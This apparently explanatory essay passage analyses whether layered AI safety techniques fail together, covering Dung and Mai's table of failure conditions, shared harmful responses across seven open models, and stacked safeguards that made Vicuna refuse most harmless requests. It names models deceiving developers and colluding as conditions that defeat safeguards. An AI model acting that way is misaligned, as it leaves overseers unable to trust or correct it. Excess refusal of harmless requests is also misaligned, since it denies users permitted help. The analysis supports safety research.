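The three techniques that are easiest to use with current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) may all fail under five of the seven conditions in the table. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three is very risky. They consider debate and representation engineering a promising combination, because dangerous generalization is the only condition under which both may fail. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two techniques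 can be combined.

Dung and Mai stress that these judgements are tentative. Some are also inconsistent. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many techniques, and would have found less overlap if they had included each technique's particular weaknesses.

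Even a completely reliable table would not give a probability of joint failure, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is to arise or how likely each technique is to fail when it does. If there is a 5% chance that models start deceiving their developers early in training, and two techniques then each fail half the time, independently of each other, the condition adds 0.05 × 0.5², or 1.25 percentage points, to the risk that both fail. If each technique fails a tenth of the time, the condition adds only 0.05 percentage points, but the entries in the table would be the same.

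Few experiments have tested whether AI safeguards miss the same cases. Goel and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complementary safeguard, but the research found that it works in much the same way as training the model to refuse. Safeguards with different names and purposes may therefore offer less separate protection than they seem to.

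Data on how often different models respond harmfully give a rough idea of the overlap in their safety training. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 5,992 responses from each of seven open models. At least one model responded harmfully to 8.5% of the prompts, and all seven did so for only 3.5% of those, which works out to about 18 prompts. Most failures were therefore not shared by every model. But if the models had failed independently and equally often, each would have failed on about 1.3% of prompts, and all seven would practically never have failed on the same one. The models came from only three families and differed mainly in things other than training technique, so these data don't test Dung and Mai's table.

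### Are imperfect layers still worth having?

Dung and Mai argue that they are, because no known technique is reliable enough to depend on alone. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of a second safeguard without necessarily eliminating it. If the first safeguard misses a case with probability p, adding a second reduces the misses by

p × (1 − the chance that the second misses, given that the first has)

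A second safeguard helps whenever it catches something the first does not. Even Yang's two Claude judges, which overlapped heavily, together missed half as many dangerous actions as either did alone.

The formula also shows why a developer might prefer the less accurate of two candidate safeguards. Suppose an existing filter misses 10% of harmful cases. The first candidate misses only 5% of all harmful cases, but 40% of those that get past the existing filter. The second misses 20%, whether or not the existing filter catches them. Adding the first would leave a joint miss rate of 4%, while adding the second would leave 2%, even though the second misses four times as many cases by itself. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different circumstances, even over more reliable ones.

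This argument supports adding a safeguard to a system that a developer would deploy anyway. It gives much weaker support for deploying a more dangerous system on the grounds that several layers protect it, because that decision requires knowing how rarely all the layers fail together. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every layer, the chance that they all fail is at least 1%, however many layers there are. Dung and Mai therefore think developers should proceed more cautiously if their safety techniques turn out to have highly correlated failures.

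Extra safeguards can also block harmless requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, Vicuna failed to answer 8% of a set of harmless requests without safeguards, 26% with the guard model, and 83% with all seven safeguards, including many that it had answered with each safeguard alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the seven safeguards together let through only two. The six safeguards added to the guard model barely reduced the success of attacks, so almost all they did was stop the model from answering harmless requests.
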